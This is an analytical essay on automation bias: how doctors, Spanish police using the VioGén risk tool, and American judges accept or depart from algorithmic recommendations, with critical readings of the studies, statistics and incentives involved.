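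Warnings may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract's claim that this preserves clinical judgment goes further than the result, because although the doctors may have thought harder when the light was red, they may also have deferred to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT.

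Doctors also fail to take good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, as *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises it, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a later trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. So the fact that doctors sometimes accept wrong answers doesn't mean they accept too many answers overall.

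Most of this evidence comes from written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A doctor reading a written case has the same information as the model, so she can't reject its advice because of something only she knows about the patient. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how doctors in a clinic use information that the model lacks.

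A trial with real patients gives more reassuring, though ambiguous, evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's input. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell them apart, which the paper calls compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. But the notes would also look alike if doctors copied a chatbot that wrote roughly what they would have written anyway.

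### Losing the skill to disagree

People's use of advice can change with experience. Judges in Virginia, for instance, used sentencing scores less over time. Advice may also change people's own skill. An official who stops practising her own judgment may eventually be unable to form a good first answer to compare with the computer's. The weight of advice would not capture this change, because it is calculated from her first answer, whatever its quality.

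Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

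Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If this is a loss of skill, it happened remarkably fast. The study was observational, though, and much else changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The reason for the examination was unknown in 37 per cent of cases, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres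 where they had been highest at the start, as we would expect if those earlier results had been partly luck.

A decline in unaided skill alone would not easily explain the results from the "on" days. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In a review of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, such software raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Something that affected every examination, such as the patients or the workload, could explain both falls, as could doctors looking less carefully whether the software was on or off. The difference between the "on" days and the earlier period may also be partly due to chance, since it was not statistically significant.

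The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. These are the more dangerous growths, so the fall in detection may have mattered less to patients than the headline figure suggests. But they are rare, so a study of this size could easily miss a decline.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accepted that behaviour had changed but objected to calling it deskilling. They prefer "skill reallocation", because once software reliably spots growths, doctors may spend their attention on exposing more of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They propose that hospitals schedule regular practice without the software and measure performance separately with and without it. The Polish study didn't measure where the doctors' attention went, so reallocation is as much a guess as deskilling. In a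 reply printed with the letter, three of the study's authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

A longer study in Japan, by Okumura and colleagues, found no such decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that the researchers followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who already found many adenomas got better, even without the software, and those who found fewer neither improved nor got worse. The research team included developers of the software. The editorial suggests that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but the Polish study included only experienced ones.

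*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors working without the software found more large adenomas than those using it, and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. But doctors rarely overlook invasive cancers, and the study did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without the software may have been sicker.

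If the Polish result is real, it also affects how we measure displacement. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI when doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. The same problem arises wherever researchers estimate $a_0$, the rate of agreement without advice, from people who use the advice in other cases. If using the recommendation had changed how the Dane County judge assessed every defendant, comparing cases with and without it would not have detected the change.

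## Workplaces where staff rarely depart from the recommendation

Most of the people in these experiments could reject the advice without consequences. At work, rejecting it often takes time and an explanation, and it may annoy a supervisor. An organisation can therefore keep departures rare without forbidding them, even if its staff don't trust the software.

### The price of a departure

A workplace can discourage departures by asking for written reasons only from staff who depart from the recommendation, as the Polish job centres did. If a departure needs a supervisor's approval, staff also have to persuade the supervisor, as ICE officers found when they ordered a release. Less obviously, if a manager sets targets for finished cases, every departure that takes extra time counts against the employee, even if the written rules encourage departures.

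Suppose a caseworker has 15 minutes for each case, and departing from the recommendation takes another 10. Three departures take as long as two cases. If she has to finish a set number by the end of the day, she will depart only where she is surest or where a mistake would do the most harm. The records will undercount her disagreements because they include only those she thought were worth the time.

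The last cost is blame, which can fall more heavily on an official who departs, as in Albright's model of bail decisions.

Several of these drawbacks may apply in VioGén, the system that Spanish police use to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner.

### Thirty-five questions and five levels

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, three years after a law on violence against women required the police to follow common procedures. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. The ministry's security department reports that officers had made more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women by January 2025 (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025).

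When a woman reports an assault, an officer interviews her, checks police records, and may speak to witnesses. The officer then completes a form, which had 39 items in the 2016 version and 35 in the 2019 version. The items include whether the man used a weapon, is excessively jealous, or has talked of suicide, and whether his attacks or threats have escalated in the past six months. One asks whether the woman thinks he could kill her. Morondo Taramundi (2025), in *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio*, explains that the officer marks each item as present, absent or unknown, and that the woman may not leave the station until the officer has finished.

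A formula weights the answers and produces one of five risk levels. Since 2019, a second formula has estimated the risk of a lethal attack before the officer sees any result. If that risk is high, the software raises the woman's level and sends a warning to the court and the prosecutors.

*La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the ministry, lists what the police had to do at each level. The table gives the main measures and the time until the next assessment. The 90-day limit at the lowest level comes from the 2019 rules.

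| Risk level | Main compulsory measures | Next assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | The same help as anyone who reports a crime, and advice on protecting herself | Within 90 days, if the case is active |
| Low | A 24-hour police number, occasional phone calls, and a warning to the man that she has police protection | 60 days |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home and workplace, and company to court if there may be a risk | 30 days |
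| High | Frequent patrols, checks on the man's movements, and pressure for electronic tracking | 7 days |
| Extreme | Constant surveillance of the woman and intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

The police must carry out these measures, as Morondo Taramundi points out. Officers have some discretion within a risk level, because the ministry also lists optional measures, such as discreet visits to a low-risk woman or moving a medium-risk woman to a shelter.

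Raising a woman's risk level creates much more work than writing down the reason for it. Over three months, a woman at medium risk needs about three new assessments and a woman at high risk needs about thirteen, as well as the extra patrols. According to a 2024 New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star, the military police in Seville receive about 20 new cases a day. A police union says some officers elsewhere are each responsible for more than 100 women.

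### Up but not down

The software shows officers a summary of their answers and asks whether they agree with the result. If they don't, they can choose another level and give their reasons. González Álvarez and his co-authors write that officers can assign whatever level they consider most appropriate, and mention no limit. But the ministry's handbook for officers, *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), says that they can raise the level but not lower it. Morondo Taramundi describes the same rule.

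This rule makes sense because an officer who wrongly lowers a score could leave a woman without a patrol she needs. It also means that the police have no discretion to give a woman less protection than the software assigns. An officer who is sure that a score is too high has to accept it and is recorded as agreeing.

Courts receive the score, the risk factors behind it and any correction by the officer, but they don't have to follow them. A judge in Málaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women rated at negligible or low risk, and sometimes finds no danger to women rated at medium or high risk (BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025)).

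### Who gets the blame

People who have studied VioGén disagree about whether it protects officers from blame. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on the system, told the New York Times that it "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. Morondo Taramundi worries that poorly trained staff will use the score to avoid responsibility. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher on how AI influences decisions, thinks the system gets credit for successes, but "if the system fails, it's a human error." If she is right, officers gain little protection by accepting its results.

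The case of Stefany González Escarraman partly supports each view. In 2016 she reported that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately, so the score did not protect the state from liability. The Star does not report whether the officer faced any consequences.

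Fear of blame should also push officers towards raising scores, because everyone will see the mistake if a man kills a woman rated low-risk. ICE officers often departed from the recommendation in the cautious direction, towards detention. Spanish police can only raise scores, but they seem to do so in about one case in twenty. One possible reason is that the police must provide the extra protection themselves. They may also think the scores are right.

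### One figure from 2014

The figure of one in twenty comes from the claim, repeated in nearly every account of VioGén, that officers keep the computed level in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, lists the claim prominently among its results in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Its full report, *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), credits the figure to a 2014 study by Jorge Zurita Bayona.

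González Álvarez and his co-authors cite the same study for agreement "of the order of" 95 per cent. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) and the BBC also trace the figure to a 2014 study. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, takes it from Eticas. Only the New York Times attributes it to officials who spoke to its reporters, and who may have been repeating the study.

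These findings do not independently confirm each other, because Zurita Bayona also contributed to the ministry's book. His study is also older than the forms introduced in 2016 and 2019, so officers may now accept more or fewer scores. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how the police use the tool.

If officers had followed the recommendation 95 per cent of the time throughout, they would still have departed from it in about 355,000 of the 7.1 million assessments, presumably giving reasons in most cases.

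### The women who were killed

Current or former partners have killed 990 women in Spain since 2007, and the police had assessed 247 of them with VioGén, according to the ministry figures in the New York Times investigation. The ministry would not release the scores of those 247 women, but the reporters found scores for 98 of them in reports by a judicial agency from 2010 to 2022. VioGén had rated 55 of the 98 as negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, but nobody outside the ministry knows the scores of the other 149.

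That 56 per cent looks damning until we compare it with everyone else. About 83 per cent of the women with active cases in 2024 were also at negligible or low risk. Women at medium risk or above were about 17 per cent of active cases but 43 of the 98 killings. For each woman on the list, that makes killings nearly four times as common at the higher levels:

$$\frac{43/17}{55/83} \approx 3.8$$

This comparison is rough, because the killings happened over many years and the caseload is from a single year. Women at the higher levels also got more protection, so the difference in danger may have been greater than the comparison shows. Still, the calculation suggests the scores separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, and that most of the deaths came from the lower levels largely because most of the women were at those levels.

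According to a leaked 2014 judicial document cited by AlgorithmWatch, 14 of the 15 women killed that year after reporting their attacker had been rated as low or "non-specific" risk. Eticas counts 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had reported violence but were not given a risk level that brings police protection, though VioGén did not exist for the first four of those years.

These figures don't show whether any officer saw the danger but was dissuaded by the score. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the officer accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. Neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school said they had seen signs of trouble, but both told the New York Times that the police never interviewed them. The police report noted that Hemid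 was tired and wanted to go home.

If the officer didn't suspect that the score was too low, it didn't displace a better judgment of his. But the form may have encouraged him to stop once he had an answer to every question, which would be the kind of displacement that critics of objectified data describe. One case can't show which explanation is right, and an officer with a paper checklist and a tired witness might also have stopped there.

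The score also affected what others did. Hemid's brother-in-law said he asked her public lawyer for help when her husband kept threatening her, and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

### In defence of VioGén

The ministry argues that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. By its figures, partners have killed about 0.03 per cent of the 814,000 women who reported violence, or one in 3,300. An officer who assessed one new woman every working day would need about fifteen years to see 3,300. Officers could hardly learn from experience which women with low scores will be killed, so the rarity of homicide makes prediction hard for them as well as for the software.

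Repeat violence is much more common, and officers could learn more from it. About 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk have reported further harm. The ministry says repeat attacks have fallen from 40 per cent of cases to about 15 per cent since 2007, and credits VioGén with part of the fall. But there is no comparison group, and the specialised courts and prosecutors created by the 2004 law may also have contributed. The figure also depends on women coming back to report.

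A team under Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, tested the system's predictions in a 2017 study and found AUCs between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch. These scores are at least as good as those of the pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed. The study may understate how well VioGén ranks cases, because protection can prevent the attacks that a high score predicts.

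Defenders also ask what officers would do without the software. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advised on its design, gives the example of a young, inexperienced officer who meets a victim late at night. The example is realistic, since in 2017 the Guardia Civil, which polices rural Spain, had 654 specialists in crimes against women and children, fewer than one per station. Replacing an untrained officer's first impression with a score may well be an improvement.

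AlgorithmWatch reports that the 2004 law called for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors, and that Spain cut these teams back sharply after the 2008 financial crisis. Some of the professional judgment missing from VioGén is therefore that of these specialists, rather than that of untrained officers. Since September 2021, forensic professionals have had a module in the system for making their own risk assessments.

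### The overhaul of 2025

The ministry announced VioGén 2 in January 2025, and the new protocol took effect on 30 June. The software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and officers have to enter more information about her (The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025)). The protocol also adds procedures for complex cases, such as men who attack one partner after another, along with more alerts to judges and prosecutors.

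A killing in February 2025 had shown that the problem extended beyond the lowest risk levels. Lina, a mother in Benalmádena, had reported threats by her former partner. VioGén rated her risk as medium, and a court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later, before her 30-day review was due, she died in a fire at her home, and the police arrested the former partner.

Sanz Gallardo describes the overhaul as an attempt to give officers more room for their own judgment. The extra information may help with that, but removing the lowest level reduces that room, because the ministry corrected those scores itself instead of relying on officers to raise them. If many past departures raised a score from negligible to low, the adherence rate will now go up even if officers are just as willing to disagree.

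Other institutions are still joining the system, including the Madrid region, which signed an agreement on 5 May 2026 to bring in its own services (Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad* (2026)). Evidence on how officers use the new version is harder to find, and Sanz Gallardo's 2026 article still relies on the 95 per cent figure.

### Agreement or deference?

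Eticas concludes from that figure that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. Sanz Gallardo agrees and suggests that this may happen because officers are short of time, use the first result they see as the reference point for everything else (anchoring), and receive the level with a set of measures ready to apply. Both the conclusion and the explanation are plausible, but an adherence rate alone can't confirm them.

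Officers could agree with the software quite often by accident. Take a simple split between the two lower levels, with 83 per cent of women, and the three higher ones, with 17 per cent. Imagine an officer who puts the same shares of women in each group but whose choices have nothing to do with the software's. He and the software would still agree in about 72 per cent of cases:

$$0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.72$$

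He thinks the software's level is too low in $0.83 \times 0.17 \approx 14$ per cent of cases and too high in another 14 per cent. Because the rule allows him only to raise scores, he can act only on the first group. Even if he raises every score he thinks is too low, his adherence rate is 86 per cent.

An officer with a more realistic disagreement rate could accept 95 per cent of recommendations without ever deferring to the software's judgment. If he disagreed with 10 in 100, and wanted to raise five and lower five, the ministry's rule would let him correct five and make him accept the other five, regardless of how much he trusted the software. This could explain the 2014 figure only if the rule already applied then, which is unclear from the ministry's book.

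Like the Polish clerks, officers influence the score through the answers they enter. On the form for later assessments, they record whether the man shows remorse and whether they agree with the woman's own estimate of her risk. González Álvarez and his co-authors found that the form's results in practice differed somewhat from those in the sample used to build it. They weren't surprised, because they expected officers to use the system according to their own "best judgment and experience". This suggests that some officers steer the result through their answers, and those who do have little reason to depart from it.

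The direct evidence on what officers think is poor. The same book describes an anonymous survey in which about 90 per cent of officers rated the protective measures as moderately or highly useful. But only 2 per cent of the system's users took part, and the questions were about the measures, not the scores. A group of Spanish associations reported to the Council of Europe's monitors in 2018 that officers generally fail to correct mistaken scores, but the passage that Morondo Taramundi quotes gives no figures. Such failures would be deference if the officers had noticed the mistakes.

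### Telling them apart

Agudo suggests that people should state their decision before they see the computer's. For VioGén, this would provide the missing $a_0$, the rate of agreement without advice. In a random sample of cases, officers could choose a risk level before seeing the software's, and the woman could get the higher of the two levels to avoid putting her at risk. If officers' first choices matched the software's about 95 per cent of the time, agreement would explain most of the adherence rate. If they matched only 75 per cent of the time, and officers in the ordinary procedure seldom raised a score, deference or disincentives to depart would be a better explanation.

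The ministry probably already has the records to check whether officers accept more scores when they are busy. Agreement shouldn't depend on workload, but officers at a busy police station have less time to depart from the recommendation. If the same officers raise fewer scores in weeks with many new cases, when the women's answers are otherwise similar, they are letting some results stand that they would correct if they had time.

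The change of form in March 2019 offers another test. According to López Ossorio, the number of women rated at high risk almost doubled with the new version, and the number rated at extreme risk also rose. The women reporting violence can hardly have changed that much overnight. Officers who formed their own view should have raised the scores of many similar women under the old form, and needed to do so less often under the new one. If they hardly ever raised scores before the change and accepted the higher levels after it, they were probably following the software both times.

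Eticas proposes that officers write a justification alongside every score. Accepting a score would then take as much writing as changing it. Overworked officers might paste in the same sentence each time, but a higher departure rate under the new rule would show that the extra paperwork had deterred some departures.

Researchers could run most of these tests if they had the computed level, the final level and the officer's reasons for each case. The ministry has seldom given academics access to VioGén's data, and López Ossorio told the BBC that an external audit could compromise the women's security.

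## Courts where judges often depart from the recommendation

American judges reject computed advice far more often than Spanish police officers, who seem to change about one VioGén score in twenty. In Virginia, judges accepted fewer than half of the recommendations to divert a convicted person from jail or prison, and some judges in Pennsylvania didn't know their courts had a tool to consult. The American courts are also easier to study than VioGén, because Virginia releases its sentencing records and a county in Wisconsin let researchers run a randomised trial.

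### A tick on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds for the longer sentences, the state aimed to divert 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Its Sentencing Commission built a risk score to select them, and courts statewide began using it in July 2002. The score covers people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud, and predicts whether they will be convicted of another felony within three years. It uses their age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. The commission set the cut-off so that the lowest-risk quarter fell below it.

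A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets. If the defendant scores below the cut-off, they tick a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, just under the sentence that the state's voluntary guidelines suggest. A judge who wants to see the score has to look through the worksheets.

Judges in Virginia must write down their reasons for any sentence outside the guidelines. But when a ticked box recommends diversion, diverting the defendant and jailing him both comply with the guidelines. Judges can therefore reject the recommendation without giving a written reason, whereas Polish clerks had to type one for every profile they changed.

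*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) tests whether the recommendation affected sentences by comparing people whose scores fell just either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, even though they rejected it more often than not.

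To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the score was introduced. For nonviolent offenders, the rate of incarceration and the length of sentences hardly changed, because judges had become more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. If judges had incarcerated more of the people most likely to reoffend as a result, reoffending should have fallen, but there was no robust evidence that it did. Only about 70 per cent of the defendants who looked eligible had an assessment on file, which would have diluted any effect.

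Judges also appeared to use the score less over time. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges didn't find it useful, which is the obvious explanation. Alternatively, judges may have learned from its recommendations how to recognize low-risk defendants, and no longer needed it.

### Young defendants with high scores

Young people reoffend more, so being young raises a defendant's risk score considerably. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they think a 20-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Relative to older defendants, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences by 12 per cent after courts began using the score. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been about four times as large, at 15 percentage points and 53 per cent.

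These departures had little to do with private information, since a defendant's age is part of the record, $X$. The judges and the commission both knew the defendant's age but disagreed about how it should count. A more accurate score wouldn't settle that disagreement and could make it worse, because it might give youth still more weight.

This is probably part of why reoffending didn't fall. Stevenson and Doleac looked at two other explanations. They found that incarceration reduced new convictions for up to seven years after sentencing, which counts against the idea that prison made high-risk people more likely to offend later. The evidence is mixed on whether the score was poor. Even their own improved version explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in who reoffended, although both it and the original sorted many defendants by risk.

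In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude from simulations that strictly following the algorithm's recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Whether the judges were right to depart from the recommendations depends on how one weighs those two results.

Judges used their discretion to protect young defendants, but they also used it in less principled ways. They were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores. Racial disparities didn't measurably grow across the state, although the disparity in sentence lengths may have increased moderately. Disparities did grow in the courts where the score had the most influence.

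Some of the discretion in the data also belongs to prosecutors. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defense often seem to agree on a sentence that the judge only has to approve. The score is available while they negotiate, so some sentences recorded as judges' decisions are bargains that prosecutors made knowing the score.

Virginia also has a separate score for sex offenders, which the state designed to permit harsher sentences but not lighter ones. A high score raises the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent. People just above a cut-off got sentences about 34 per cent longer than people just below it. Yet average sentences for rape fell after the tool was introduced, because judges became more lenient with low scorers.

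Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover. That fits the blame theory from Kentucky and what many judges told them in interviews, but sex offenders made up only 3 per cent of the sample. The judges may also have decided that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought.

### A trial with one judge

The Dane County trial avoids most of the difficulties of comparing years or groups. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases only, staff gave the judge a printout with the Public Safety Assessment scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

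In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes told the judge how long the defendant had lived in the area, or whether he had a job and family there. The PSA includes none of this, so the judge had a fair amount of private information to weigh against the score.

In each half of the 1,891 cases, the judge released 705 people on a signature. As in Virginia, the score changed who got the lenient decision rather than how many did. The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published show where the rise in agreement, from about 70 to 76 per cent, came from:

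| Recommendation | Agreement without seeing it | Agreement after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the printout reduced the judge's errors. They count it as an error to release someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or to demand cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. The second kind of error can't be observed, because nobody knows how a person who got cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature.

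Randomisation gets round this. Let $q$ be the share of defendants who would behave well if released on a signature. The people wrongly given cash bail are those well-behaved people minus the ones the judge released. So

$$\text{error rate} = \underbrace{\text{released, misbehaved}}_{\text{observed}} + q - \underbrace{\text{released, behaved}}_{\text{observed}}$$

Nobody knows $q$, but chance made it about equal in the two groups, so it drops out when we subtract one error rate from the other. For missed hearings, the counts in Imai and colleagues give

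$$\frac{221-484}{948}-\frac{218-487}{943}\approx 0.008$$

The judge's error rate was about 0.8 percentage points higher with the printout. For new crimes, the error rate fell by 1.7 points, and for new violent crimes it rose by 2.0 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change.

This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. A rough calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error for missed hearings of about 7 percentage points either way, and the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 points. Even if all the extra agreements had corrected mistakes, the trial probably would not have detected the improvement. The trial shows that the score changed few decisions, but it provides much weaker evidence about whether those changes were good.

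The comparison between the judge and the algorithm alone is more informative, although the algorithm didn't set bail for any defendant in the trial. This comparison depends only on the 516 cases in which the two disagreed. In 357 of them the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, so the researchers could see what happened. For the other 159 they had to work out the best and worst possible outcomes.

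Ben-Michael and colleagues found that automatically following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made alone, both for missed hearings and for violent crime. Most of the extra errors were decisions to require cash bail when it was not needed. A large language model deciding in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

The result partly reflects the PSA's cut-off for recommending cash bail. The PSA recommended it in 36 per cent of cases, and the judge demanded it in 25 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues' basic measure treats a needless bail demand and a missed hearing as equally bad. Since most people return to court, a rule that requires cash bail more often will tend to do worse on that measure. The same scores with a more lenient cut-off might have done as well as the judge.

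A more awkward problem is that only one judge took part in the trial, as Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. The sample of 1,891 is large enough for studying defendants, but it doesn't show how other judges would respond to the recommendations. Another judge might have followed every recommendation or ignored them all.

Raji and Liu also argue that the trial's design may have weakened the effect. A judge who gets a score for only half of her cases may ignore it in all of them, because people like to treat similar cases alike, but rely on it once she has it for every case. If so, the trial understates the effect of full adoption. Their argument rests on models and simulations, and Imai and colleagues report evidence that the cases in the trial did not influence one another, so it is a reason for caution more than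 a finding.

### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool

The philosopher Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in Pennsylvania, where courts had to start consulting a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in the early months of the pandemic. Her interviews, summarised in *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), give evidence of judges' thinking that the Virginia records and the trial could not. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the instrument and called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing".

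Some judges did object to scores on principle. One worried that a formula would take away "my ability to see the humanity of the people in front of me", which is close to Završnik's complaint. But Pruss found that such worries were secondary. Most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing, and even self-described "cheerleaders" for risk assessment did not find this tool useful.

The main problem was how little the tool offered judges. During years of public hearings, activists, lawyers and academics had persuaded the state's sentencing commission to remove its most controversial parts, including the display of risk scores to judges. Judges saw only a suggestion to order "additional information" about low- and high-risk defendants, usually a report by a probation officer. In Philadelphia and Pittsburgh's Allegheny County, those reports contained things a judge could find out by talking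 to the defendant. In some other counties, they already included a different risk assessment. A report could also take 60 days, and one judge refused to keep people in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so".

Others had never found out where the recommendation would appear. One judge was attending a virtual training session during the interview with Pruss.

Little of this is algorithm aversion. The judges weren't rejecting advice about the sentence itself, and a judge who won't wait 60 days for a report with no new information would presumably turn down the same suggestion from a clerk. Pennsylvania is therefore good evidence that judges can ignore a tool without consequences, but we can learn little from it about how they would respond to a score that gave them new information.

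### Citing a score without following it

In other courts, judges often talk about the scores. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, 44 per cent of the judges who handled bail hearings there. Esthappan also spent 50 hours observing one of the courts. In most of the hearings observed, the judge began by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges habitually said "despite the [risk score]" and gave a short moral assessment of the case.

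A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old man charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack. She dismissed his score, which was high because of his long criminal record. In a hearing that Esthappan watched months later, Garcia interrupted a defence lawyer who was arguing for release based on a low score, and ordered detention. The defendant had been carrying a gun with an extended magazine, which the score did not take into account.

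Garcia announced that she was overruling the score, but when a judge agrees with the score, it is harder to tell whether it influenced her. A judge might make up her mind from the charge and the police report and only then look at the score. If it matched her decision in 70 cases out of 100, she might say in those cases that it guided her, and in the other 30 that she decided despite it. A reader of the transcripts would see the score credited with 70 decisions, although it changed none of them.

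Tools that give several scores make this even easier. The young shoplifter from the PSA example scored 4 out of 6 for missing court and 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, with no flag for violence. A judge can accurately cite the lack of a violence flag to support releasing him, or the 5 to support bail.

But citing a score can also change the outcome. Judge Hall, another of Esthappan's interviewees, said that he sometimes cites a score "to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If he already thinks the defendant should go home, but would have given in to the victim without the score, then the score changes his decision without changing his opinion of the defendant. As in the bail model, the score then gives his own judgment more influence instead of displacing it.

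The judge's words are the same in both situations, so researchers can't distinguish them using transcripts alone. Esthappan proposes studying transcripts to measure how the scores affect outcomes, but researchers would also need comparable cases without a score, as in Dane County. The interviews have the same limitation, since they record what judges say they do.

Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores mainly to justify punitive decisions. I'm not sure the examples support this, because Hall's example is about leniency and Garcia needed no score to order detention. The conclusion rests more on the lopsided blame that many of these judges described, which was already seen in Kentucky.

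Some judges did rely on the scores. One, called Brown, looked for the reasons behind a high score when he had time, but found scores most useful when he had rushed into court without reading the file. Another paid attention only to very high or very low scores. Judges trusted scores less in the county where they hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, which suggests that trust in a score depends partly on who delivers it.

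The critics' argument about objectified data fits these courts rather badly. Its second step was that unrecorded facts stop counting as knowledge, but judges here routinely gave reasons in open court that came from outside the score. The opening announcement does suggest that a score carries public authority, which the judges used only when it suited them.

### How modest, and for whom?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk assessment has had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. They add that its declining use in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias. They acknowledge that their review is not systematic and that the good studies cover a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States.

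The first half of the conclusion is roughly right, though "modest" depends on the measure. One of their sources, a meta-analysis of 22 studies, found that the odds of incarceration after a tool's introduction were 0.63 times what they had been. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this small. In a court that jails half of its defendants, it would mean jailing 39 per cent instead:

$$\frac{0.63}{1+0.63}\approx 0.39$$

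That would be a large change, but it may not be real, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The review also leaves out Albright's Kentucky study, in which the recommendation removed 22 per cent of disagreements, compared with about 19 per cent in Dane County. By that measure, Kentucky and Dane County are closer than they appear from the headline figures.

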